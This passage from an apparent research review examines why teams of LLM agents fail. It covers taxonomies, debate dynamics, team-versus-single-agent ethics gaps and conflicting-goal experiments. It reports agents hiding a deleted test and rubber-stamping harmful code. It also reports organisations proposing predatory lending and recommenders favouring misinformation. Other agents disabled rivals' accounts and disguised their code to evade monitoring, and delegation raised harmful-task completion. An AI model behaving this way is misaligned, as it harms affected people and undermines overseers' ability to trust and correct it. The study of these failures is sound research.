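That 10% ceiling covers only the misalignment group, and a goal conflict can easily be given another label. For example, when the bookshop's two coders keep removing and restoring the address column, someone applying MAST to the log could reasonably record this as repeating finished steps, the most common failure. Including that label raises the ceiling to about 26%, but most repetition probably has more ordinary causes, such as a model losing track of what it has done.

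MAST would also put the other bookshop failures in neighbouring categories, hiding any conflict of goals. The deleted test, which coder A and the reviewer agreed to hide, would count as incorrect checking, as would a reviewer approving harmful work. The spreadsheet full of gift addresses would count as disobeying the task description or as incomplete checking. MAST sorts failures by what a reader can see in the text, but the reader has to infer objectives from it. To tell whether a coder was forgetful or had a rival objective, an investigator would have to run the job again with different facts or instructions.

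The choice of tasks also matters, because mathematics problems and programming exercises give every component the same target and leave little to disagree about. Agents with incompatible tasks do sabotage one another, as they did in Anthropic's contest over the programming language. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the MAST logs came from systems with a common orchestrator and workspace. When agents answer to different people and keep private records, some MAST failures, such as a lost shared history, can't arise, but new ones can, such as an agent never discovering what another can do. The MAST sample is more relevant to a composite system with a single owner, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents with different owners clash.

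Many studies also examine only failed runs. They are especially likely to miss dropped constraints, because a test that doesn't check for addresses will record the bookshop's button as a success.

Readers of the same log don't always agree, either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with a background in software engineering practised on examples, then labelled logs with four broad categories derived from MAST. Their kappa for the main category was 0.62, below the 0.88 reported for MAST with 14 categories. They agreed better on where a failure began. All three picked the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for composite systems, compared several language models as judges and found that they could assign different causes to the same failure. Diagnosis is difficult partly because a run can end in a wrong answer without any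 component reporting an error.

### The same labels on newer models

Cemri and colleagues ran their systems on models such as GPT-4o. They predicted that better models alone would not remove the failures, because an organisation of capable people can still fail if its structure is bad. Studies of 2026 models partly support this prediction, particularly for failures in checking.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the labels to successful and failed runs of three models on investigation tasks. Incorrect verification separated the two kinds of run more than any other failure:

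| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The paper's overall breakdown of failures matches the MAST percentages almost to the decimal, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication of them.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) tested an agent that could consult a stronger model while it worked. On real software bugs, verification failures remained common under every arrangement. When something other than the agent decided when it should consult, the agent also often ignored the advice. It did this much less on customer-service tasks. A system whose components rarely communicate will have few cases of ignored input because there is little input to ignore, so comparing its failure profile with that of a system whose components communicate often can mislead.

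Some newer failures don't fit the scheme well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied teams that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents working in sequence became confident because none of them checked whether the first had found any real evidence. In a third, a team seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of its members' views. The paper tentatively assigns this last case to a MAST category, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently, but the category with that number in MAST is for withheld information. All three failures can occur without the agents having different goals.

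### Teams that agree too early

Losing a correct minority view is common. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from debates in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reply again. They ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other areas, using open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Of the wrong answers, they kept the 3,211 that had taken more than one round of debate.

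Their six broad categories are reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from mistakes, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. Goal conflict isn't among them. The researchers chose the six in advance and had a language model sort the evidence into them, so they might have missed a seventh. To check, they had people who hadn't seen the list describe 200 failed debates in their own words, and 98% of the errors described fitted one of the six. This is good evidence that the list covers what went wrong in these debates. But it is weak evidence about teams whose members have different assignments, because every agent in a debate has the same question and the same reason to answer it correctly.

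Of the failed debates, 94.9% included a failure to recover from a mistake. Pitre and colleagues also had a model label 500 debates that had reached the right answer, without telling it the outcomes. They adjusted the comparison between failed and successful debates for differences in the mix of tasks.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
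| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Successful teams made ordinary mistakes as often as unsuccessful ones but corrected more of them. In the second round, after agents had read each other's answers, reasoning errors became less common but premature agreement became more common. After agreeing too early, teams went on to ignore a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.6 times the rate expected at that stage of a debate.

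Pitre and colleagues then gave the same questions to teams that differed in only one respect. Giving agents access to documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. A hierarchy made teams change their answers less often but didn't make them more accurate, and assigning explicit roles had no measurable effect. The teams mostly lacked evidence, and their members agreed too quickly.

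### A planner and a worker with the same goal

Unlike the members of a debate, an orchestrator and its workers do different jobs. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether the worker carries out the plan. They had a language model write a plan and gave it to a general-purpose agent, which used the same model and chose one action at a time in response to the latest result. A rule-based program then compared the actions with the plan. It allowed extra actions between steps, but every step it could check had to occur, and in the declared order.

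The agents kept to the plan in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the task. Plan length made a large difference. On simulated household tasks, Gemma-4-26B preserved 92% of its shortest plans and none of its longest. Nothing in the set-up gave the worker a reason to oppose the planner, since they shared a model and a task. The plan was only one item in the worker's context, and each new result from the environment was more recent and more specific.

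Departing from a plan can be sensible, for instance when the first step shows that the plan was wrong. To test whether keeping to the plan improves results, Oota and colleagues built a separate program for each of four planning styles. One followed a fixed list, one revised the remaining steps after each result, one divided the task among workers, and one tried several plans and kept the most promising attempt. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on real software bugs.

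These gains came from changing the control program but not the models or their task, which suggests that the original gap was a failure of coordination. The estimate is less clear for the household tasks, where trying several plans worked best, so part of the improvement may come from having alternatives. For every combination of model and benchmark, letting the model choose a style did worse than always using the best single style for that combination.

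### Switching the parts on and off

A component may also get in the way simply by being there. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested this by building one agent with five optional parts: an instruction to plan, access to tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect on each step. Liu tried all 32 combinations, so the design can isolate what each part contributes. These parts are additions to a single agent's prompt and have no separate conversations, so they are simpler than the components of most composite systems.

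On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. On school mathematics, tools, reasoning and reflection together gave 43% correct answers, and adding memory and planning reduced this to 24%. Liu also averaged each part's effect over all the combinations it could join. Tools raised the score on the document questions by 0.177, while planning lowered it by 0.029 there and by 0.057 on mathematics.

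Liu calls this "cross-component interference", but specific parts mostly don't seem to interfere with one another. A formula that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each part, whatever else is switched on, accounts for 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding a term for every pair of parts made the formula worse at predicting combinations it had not seen. If planning had undermined tools specifically, a term for that pair should have helped. With only 32 noisy scores, this analysis could have missed some real interactions, and in the raw scores some parts hurt in one combination and helped in another. The simplest explanation is that planning burdened a small model that had at most four short steps to answer.

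The extra parts did less harm in better models. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, adding reflection to tools raised the score on the document questions from 0.369 to 0.441, whereas it had lowered the small model's score. All five parts together still scored only 0.372. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations Liu tried scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra parts made no meaningful difference.

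### How errors grow under different structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a similar comparison on teams of full agents. They tested 260 configurations of nine models on six kinds of task, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and a planning game set in Minecraft. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that reviewed its subagents' work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with direct messages between workers.

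The best-known figure from this study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. It is easy to misread. The factor comes from an analysis of the text in the logs and estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that the team gets 17 times as many answers wrong. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times, and dividing the failure rates implied by their average success rates gives even less for most structures:

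| Structure | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Error factor in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations, the error factor had no significant effect of its own on success. The kind of task mattered far more. On financial analysis, where agents could examine regulation, company filings and operations separately, centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent. In the planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%. Logs from the game show that this was because teams divided work unnecessarily. One agent can look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A centralised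 team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to a second, although any agent could see both, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

Every configuration had the same total allowance of text, averaging 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. This makes the comparison fair, but messages between agents left fewer tokens for reasoning, so a team with a larger allowance might lose less. The most reliable pattern was that teams added little once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This is discouraging for composite systems built on stronger models, at least on tasks that one agent can manage.

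The study's closest measure of conflict is its rate of "coordination failure", a category that includes misread messages, clashes over who does what, and components with different versions of the facts. The rate was zero for independent agents, which never interact, 1.8% for centralised teams, 3.2% for decentralised teams and 12.4% for hybrid teams. Kim and colleagues attribute the hybrid rate to the complexity of having workers receive messages from both an orchestrator and their peers. Clashes over the division of work are only part of the category, so even 12.4% overstates how often goals conflicted.

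Orchestrators were better at catching omissions. Single agents left out information they had already established in 16 to 25% of cases, independent agents in 24.1%, and centralised teams in 8.3%.

### Critics that share a model with the work they check

In the main experiments by Kim and colleagues, the orchestrator ran on the same model as the subagents it checked. On average, teams with some form of checking still made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. So a critic that runs on the same model as the coder doesn't share all of the coder's errors. Liu's results with a reflection prompt also support this. Asking a model to examine its own last step helped in mathematics, and on the document questions it helped the larger model but not the smaller one.

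Pitre and colleagues found that teams running on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but were worse at recovering from mistakes. They suggest that such agents coordinate easily but share blind spots, so wrong assumptions go unchallenged. Anthropic saw how similar these agents can be when 30 of them started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a separate copy of the code for their changes and gave it the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

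Choosing a critic from another company is not a sure remedy, because losing a capable component can easily outweigh the gain from a different point of view. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams of equals scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger member.

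None of these experiments isolates the critic. A direct test would give work with planted errors to two equally capable critics, one that shares the author's model and one that doesn't, and compare what each misses. The work would also need to include errors that the author's model makes naturally, because a critic running the same model is most likely to repeat those.

### One goal, divided work and divided knowledge

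Two experiments from August 2026 show how newer models handle a shared goal when their instructions don't put them in conflict. In the first, Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own computer, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the game through pull requests, which the swarm could merge into the main version.

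In swarms of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents running on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. A merge conflict means only that two changes to the same code don't fit together. Two people with the same goal can cause one by editing a file at the same time, so these conflicts are miscoordination.

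Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly by working separately. The typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in the files it touched, so there were few places where two agents could conflict. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a good deal of shared code. Anthropic also tried assigning roles in advance and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. All the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, and their screens were very hard to understand. A high merge rate is therefore evidence of orderly work, but not of progress towards what the owner wanted.

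The second experiment divided knowledge instead of work among groups of four agents. Each group discussed a decision with two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts the others lacked, which together showed that the other option was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often fail at it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

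Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in between 17 and 36%, below the 50% expected by chance, because the shared evidence favoured the wrong answer. To choose correctly, an agent had to recognise that its own fact was decisive, and the others had to give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus. According to the theory of teams, the agents' common goal and freedom to send as many messages as the discussion allowed should have been enough to get the missing facts to whoever needed them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

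## Experiments comparing one agent with a team that shares its goal

The groups in Anthropic's voting experiment shared a goal but still did worse than a single agent, because no member had all the facts. A team can lose track of the limits its deployer set in the same way. To measure this, researchers give a model the same job alone and as a team in which every component runs on that model. Shen and colleagues did this mainly with Anthropic's Claude models. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues then looked for the cause of the difference and ways to remove it. All four researchers had also worked on the earlier study, so the later one is not an independent check.

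### The same model alone and as an organisation

Shen and colleagues wrote ten client requests to a consultancy, each modelled on a US federal agency's action against a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and notes that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. In the multi-agent organisation, managers, specialists and interns email one another in rounds, and a communications director writes the proposal. The single agent receives the list of roles and simulates a discussion among them before writing, which makes role-play a less likely explanation for any difference between the two.

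Language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and ethics. The ethics rubric came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave, so a low ethics score means Claude departed from its developer's standard.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than the single agent. Shen and colleagues report that, on the bank's request, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35 (rescaled to run from 0 to 1). The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and offered a plan to help customers build credit. The organisation proposed finding low-income zip codes and keeping borrowers there in 18-month refinancing cycles.

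Across the ten requests, the single agents' ethics scores were 2.92 points higher than the organisations' on the seven-point scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received close to the maximum ethics score. When the researchers compared only proposals, the gap was 2.27 points, so refusals account for about 22% of the original difference.

The graders might also have been rewarding cautious language. To check, the researchers asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.72 and organisations 0.38. Leaving out refusals lowered the single agents' average only to 0.70. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, and these ratings correlated only moderately with the graders' scores (0.57), so the direction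 of the gap is more certain than its size.

### How a team loses a limit

In the transcripts, agents dropped many constraints. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches contributed to the proposal without considering ethics. Single agents saw the whole request and always reasoned explicitly about ethics.

The software tasks show roughly how often this happened. In one, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views and contain little misinformation, but false articles in the data tended to attract more views. In the teams, a manager divided the work among coders, who approved each other's changes. Single agents combined a language model's judgement with hard-coded safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs. Teams relied on the language model's judgement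 in 37 of 50 runs, almost always without an explicit safeguard.

In one pair of runs, the team also changed the task's limit, which allowed misinformation in at most 5% of recommendations. The single agent's documentation repeats that figure, and its code lowers the ranking of suspicious articles. The team's documentation gives a target of 20%, and its code ranks an article higher the more it looks like misinformation. False articles made up 88% of the team's recommendations and 20% of the single agent's. The team's documentation calls the product a misinformation detection system, and a detector might sensibly list the most suspicious articles first. The coder may therefore have built a reasonable part for the wrong product, in which case the failure would be partly miscoordination.

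Agents that noticed a problem often failed to change the result. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own assignments ignored emails about ethical concerns and stopped writing to the agents who sent them. When an agent refused to take part, its colleagues continued the proposal without it. Others added caveats to a harmful plan when they could have rejected it. In the bank's case, the objections led to a section on documenting compliance, which might protect the bank from regulators but wouldn't help the borrowers.

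Reviewers in the software teams deferred to the coders. In one run, a coder proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked for approval from a colleague who had written a more balanced algorithm. The colleague approved it without mentioning the inconsistency. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

Shen and colleagues inferred these explanations from reading transcripts. They did not count how often objectors were ignored or reviewers deferred, and they did not test whether preventing either would close the gap.

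### Different organisations, different models

To test whether the result depended on how they had arranged the consultancy, the researchers sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, mixtures of roles and rules about who could email whom. These choices made little difference, though hierarchical organisations and those in which messages passed through a central agent scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more.

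The ethics gap also depended on the model. Replacing Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 almost closed it in two of three settings. In one of those two, agents decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
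| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the recommender, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same 0.213, so the gap between them did not change. In the consultancy, Opus 4.5 removed most of the organisations' ethics gap, but also most of their business advantage over a single agent, which fell from 0.550 to 0.062.

OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap. For GPT-4.1, this was because single agents also scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini's organisations did poorly on business because the agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly. Claude's constitution is an odd standard for another company's model, so Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT proposals against OpenAI's specification. Single agents and organisations still differed in only some scenarios, such as the bank's request, where the gap was 1.4 points.

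### Two targets that cannot both be met

Srinivasan and colleagues reused the sepsis and recommender tasks with a fixed team of one project manager and eight coders. The manager read the request, divided the program into eight parts and assigned one to each coder. The coders shared a folder but could not message one another.

The sepsis program had to decide whether to treat or discharge each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but any patient with sepsis who was discharged would die. The safety target was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business target was an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 patients to meet the safety target, at an average cost of $1,445. Within the budget it could treat only 14, so it would miss at least half the cases. No program could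 meet both targets, so an agent had to choose which one to give up.

The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases caught. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. The plain team caught fewer cases than a single agent on every model. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For the less capable models, it was about 5 points for Opus 4.1 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

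The models ranked differently on the recommender, where the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Someone who tested only the recommender might conclude that Mythos Preview works almost as safely in a team as alone.

### Testing, discovering and fixing

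Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less to prevent a harm than each would do alone, because each assumes it is someone else's job. Social psychologists have studied this in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s. In a coding team, diffusion of responsibility could lead a coder to think only about one module, never run the whole program, and so not learn that it discharges sick patients. A coder who does find out may decide that the fault lies in another coder's module.

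The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had seen it fail patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. It had to support each "yes" with a quotation. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program less often than single agents, even though a team counted as having tested it if just one of its nine members did. The teams also discovered harm less often and, when they did discover it, were less likely to try to fix it.

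A mediation analysis then estimates how much of the difference in safety these behaviours can explain. It starts with the average safety advantage of a single agent over a team, allowing for differences between models. It then compares runs that also match on whether anyone tested the program, and adds the other two behaviours one at a time. If teams are less safe only because they test, discover and fix less, the advantage should disappear once the runs match on all three.

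| What the comparison holds equal | Single agent's remaining advantage |
|---|---|
| Model | 24.1 points |
| Model and testing | 18.4 points |
| Model, testing and discovery | 16.8 points |
| Model, testing, discovery and attempted fix | 3.9 points |

The advantage fell 84%, from 24.1 points to 3.9, and the remaining advantage was not statistically significant. Most of the drop came with the last step. Testing still matters, because an agent can't fix a harm that nobody has found.

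The 84% is easy to over-interpret. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangement did cause the difference in safety. But they only observed the testing and fixing, and something else about a run could have affected both those behaviours and its score. The labeller also had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgements even though it had to provide quotations. Attempting a fix is also very close to the outcome, since a team that repairs its program will usually end up with a safer one. The analysis is good evidence that the teams' programs were less safe because the teams failed to find and repair the harm, but weaker evidence of why they failed to do so.

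On the recommender, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. One reason is that agents rarely discovered any harm. In the plain team, an agent did so in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, and never with Mythos Preview. The behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Most of the gap on this task must come from something else, such as the choices coders made while writing their modules.

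### A safety lead and a safety document

To see whether assigning responsibility would help, the researchers tried several ways of doing so, along with more familiar remedies. In one arrangement, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements of the whole system before dividing the work, and every coder received it. A third combined the two.

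The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the plain team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Share explained by testing, discovery and fixing | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% | 4.3 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% | 1.5 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% | 5.3 points |
| Lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% | 8.5 points |
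| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% | 12.4 points |

The combination was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks, including in the worst tenth of runs, though on the recommender teams of Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent. The lead alone worked well on sepsis but barely helped on the recommender. Group chat helped most with the newest models. With Mythos Preview it recovered 54 of the 59 points lost on sepsis, but with Opus 4.6 it made the result slightly worse.

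Review did not reliably help, whether each coder had a separate reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everyone. Each coder needed approval before finishing a piece of work. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not make the results reliable. This is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that reviewers were deferential, and it raises concerns about relying on a critic to make a composite system safe.

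Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap on the sepsis task. These coders had much the same instruction as the safety lead, including to fix problems in other people's modules. The main difference was that eight coders had the job instead of one. This result is better evidence for diffusion of responsibility than the mediation analysis. If the gap had arisen only because the coders' instructions lacked the safety target, giving it to all of them should have worked at least as well as giving it to one. Timing could also explain the result, because a coder who finishes early has no complete program to test, while a lead responsible for the whole may know to wait for one.

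The safety document seems to work differently. It hardly changed how often teams tested the program or discovered harm, and 14.4 points of its 15.2-point effect remained after the mediation analysis accounted for all three behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules. For example, the coder who writes the rule for uncertain cases might decide to treat those patients, which would make the program safer from the start. The researchers reached this explanation by elimination and did not measure caution directly. If this explanation is right, the document improves the first version of the program, and the lead catches some of the remaining faults.

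Srinivasan and colleagues then tried both remedies in the consultancy, where the lead was an ethics specialist with authority over the team but outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, the specialist alone raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a document raised it further. Paliskara and colleagues similarly found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results among agents that shared a budget on behalf of different people.

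It is unclear whether workers need to know who is in charge. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) compared teams with a visible leader, no leader, or a hidden orchestrator whose edits appeared to the workers as policy updates. All 125 teams that reviewed a flawed software plan found at least one of its three planted errors, and together they missed an error only three times. The task was too easy to show whether hiding the orchestrator helps or harms the work. Fukui also reports more "dissociation" under a hidden orchestrator in a separate discussion task. However, the measure combines keyword counts with the share of actions that agents wrote in a private channel, and an agent told to work behind the scenes has an obvious reason to write privately.

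### Do better models close the gap?

The two studies' results on sepsis conflict. Their scores are roughly comparable because both rise with the share of cases caught, although Shen and colleagues rescaled theirs.

| Model | Gap in Shen and colleagues | Gap in Srinivasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 15 points | 5 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 1 point | Not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | 1 point |
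| Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 35 points |
| Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 36 points |
| Mythos Preview | Not tested | 59 points |

In the later study, the best models had the largest gaps, although the earlier study alone might suggest that progress in training would solve the problem. The teams differed, since the coders in the earlier study had to approve one another's work and those in the later study's plain team had no contact. That difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding review to the later team did not reliably help. Structure hardly mattered in the sample of 90 organisations, but this doesn't settle the question, because all of them were consultancies and the coding teams may respond differently.

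One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that newer models follow their assignments more closely. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that freely rewrites other agents' work can also cause harm. Training a model to respect such boundaries could make it safer alone but less safe in a team where the division of tasks leaves no agent responsible for the overall result.

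A small gap between the team and the single agent can also be misleading. With Sonnet 4.6, the plain team caught almost as many sepsis cases as the single agent, but adding both a safety lead and a document raised the team's score by 19 points. The plain team therefore had plenty of room to improve, and it came close to the single agent only because the single agent was no more careful.

The consultancy results show no clear trend either. Srinivasan and colleagues confirmed the gap for Opus 4.1 and found some gaps for Opus 4.7, with smaller ones for the other models. When the prompts stressed business results, Opus 4.7's organisations scored 0.8 to 0.95 points below its single agent on the seven-point scale. That comparison is missing 81 of the 150 single-agent runs, mostly because the grading software failed. The gap was between 0.5 and 1.2 points in two checks that allowed for the missing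 runs.

### Beyond Claude

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the clearest gaps in the earlier study also came from Claude. Evidence from other companies' models is harder to interpret because the experiments test different things. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three. All six judged directly harming one person to help others more acceptable after discussion. The groups had no separate tasks, so division of work can't explain the shift. But the cases were hypothetical, and agents may act differently when they have a job to do.

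In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful requests, first directly and then through a pair of agents in which one could delegate to the other. The table shows how often the agent that did the work completed it in full.

| Model | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% |
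| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% |

These figures partly overstate the harm from delegation. The delegating agent was under pressure, such as a deadline, that the single agent did not face. When Ying and colleagues removed the pressure, DeepSeek's rate in a pair fell to 47%, still above its rate alone. They also counted a task as complete if the second agent carried out whatever instruction it received. In 69% of tasks, GPT-5 removed the harmful part of the request before delegating, so some of the work its partner completed may have been harmless. DeepSeek's increase is more convincing because it passed on the harmful intent in 65% of tasks.

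Results from DeepSeek are also evidence of diffusion of responsibility outside Claude. When Ying and colleagues warned the delegating DeepSeek agent that logs would trace every action back to it, the share of tasks in which it passed on the harm fell from 65% to 6%. The same warning raised GPT-5's rate of completed tasks from 37% to 53%, although it is again unclear what that rate counts.

Claude was safer in a pair than alone, the reverse of what Shen and colleagues found in their consultancy. The requests in this experiment were more openly harmful, which may have made them easier to recognise. The structure may also matter, because a refusal by either agent in a chain of two stops the work, while in an organisation where many agents email one another, the others can carry on without the agent that refuses.

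### Is one agent the right standard?

Both studies treat a single agent's behaviour as the standard for a team. This is reasonable in the consultancy, because the requests recreate conduct that regulators pursued and human raters also preferred the single agents' proposals. It is less clearly reasonable in the software tasks. The client in the sepsis task set two targets without ranking them, so a single agent that exceeds the budget has chosen between them, just as a team has. Most people would agree with its choice, since the alternative is letting patients die. But a program can score highly for catching cases and still be useless. In the earlier study, single agents running on Opus 4.5 mostly wrote a simple prompt that treated every patient by default, which catches every case of sepsis but does no triage and incurs the greatest possible cost.

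Srinivasan and colleagues compared the teams with an ordinary single agent and with one whose prompt stressed its responsibility for safety. The second comparison keeps an arrangement from seeming better than a single agent merely because it reminds the team about safety. Caution was harder to separate from skill. A team may miss more cases because it chose to spend less, or because its program is worse at recognising sepsis. Comparing how many cases each program misses for the same amount of money would help to distinguish these explanations.

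The software scores also don't reward the most useful response, which is to tell the client that the targets conflict and ask which matters more. They depend only on what the finished program does, so an agent that reported the conflict would score no better than one that silently chose the same compromise.

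## Experiments in which agents are given incompatible goals

In the sepsis task, one team had to choose between two targets. If each target is assigned to a different agent, no agent has to choose, and each can pursue its own at the others' expense.

### Three orders for one program

Anthropic designed its migration experiment, in which agents compete over a program's language, after seeing similar behaviour in a real deployment. It told three agents to rewrite the same Python server, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. The server ran on a shared virtual machine, and each agent worked from its own separate machine. At the start, all three had administrator rights over the shared machine, and none knew about the others. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

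With every model, the agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They began to protect their own versions and sabotage the others. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. One agent running on Opus 4.6, for example, planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone.

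Each agent was only following its own orders, but an agent whose work kept disappearing had some reason to suspect an attack. The sabotage therefore came partly from the incompatible orders and partly from the agents' ignorance of one another's orders. In some episodes, the agents stopped sabotaging the others after working out that the others had conflicting orders. Anthropic varied only the model, so it is unclear how much milder the conflicts would have been if the agents had known about one another from the start or had lacked administrator rights.

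Agents can overwrite one another's work through poor coordination, even when their goals don't conflict. When Anthropic had a group of agents try to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. The migration agents also took steps to disable their rivals.

### How the contests ended

Anthropic counted a contest as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one withdrew, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The other contests were still going when time ran out.

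Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Anthropic attributes this to the two models' failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce.

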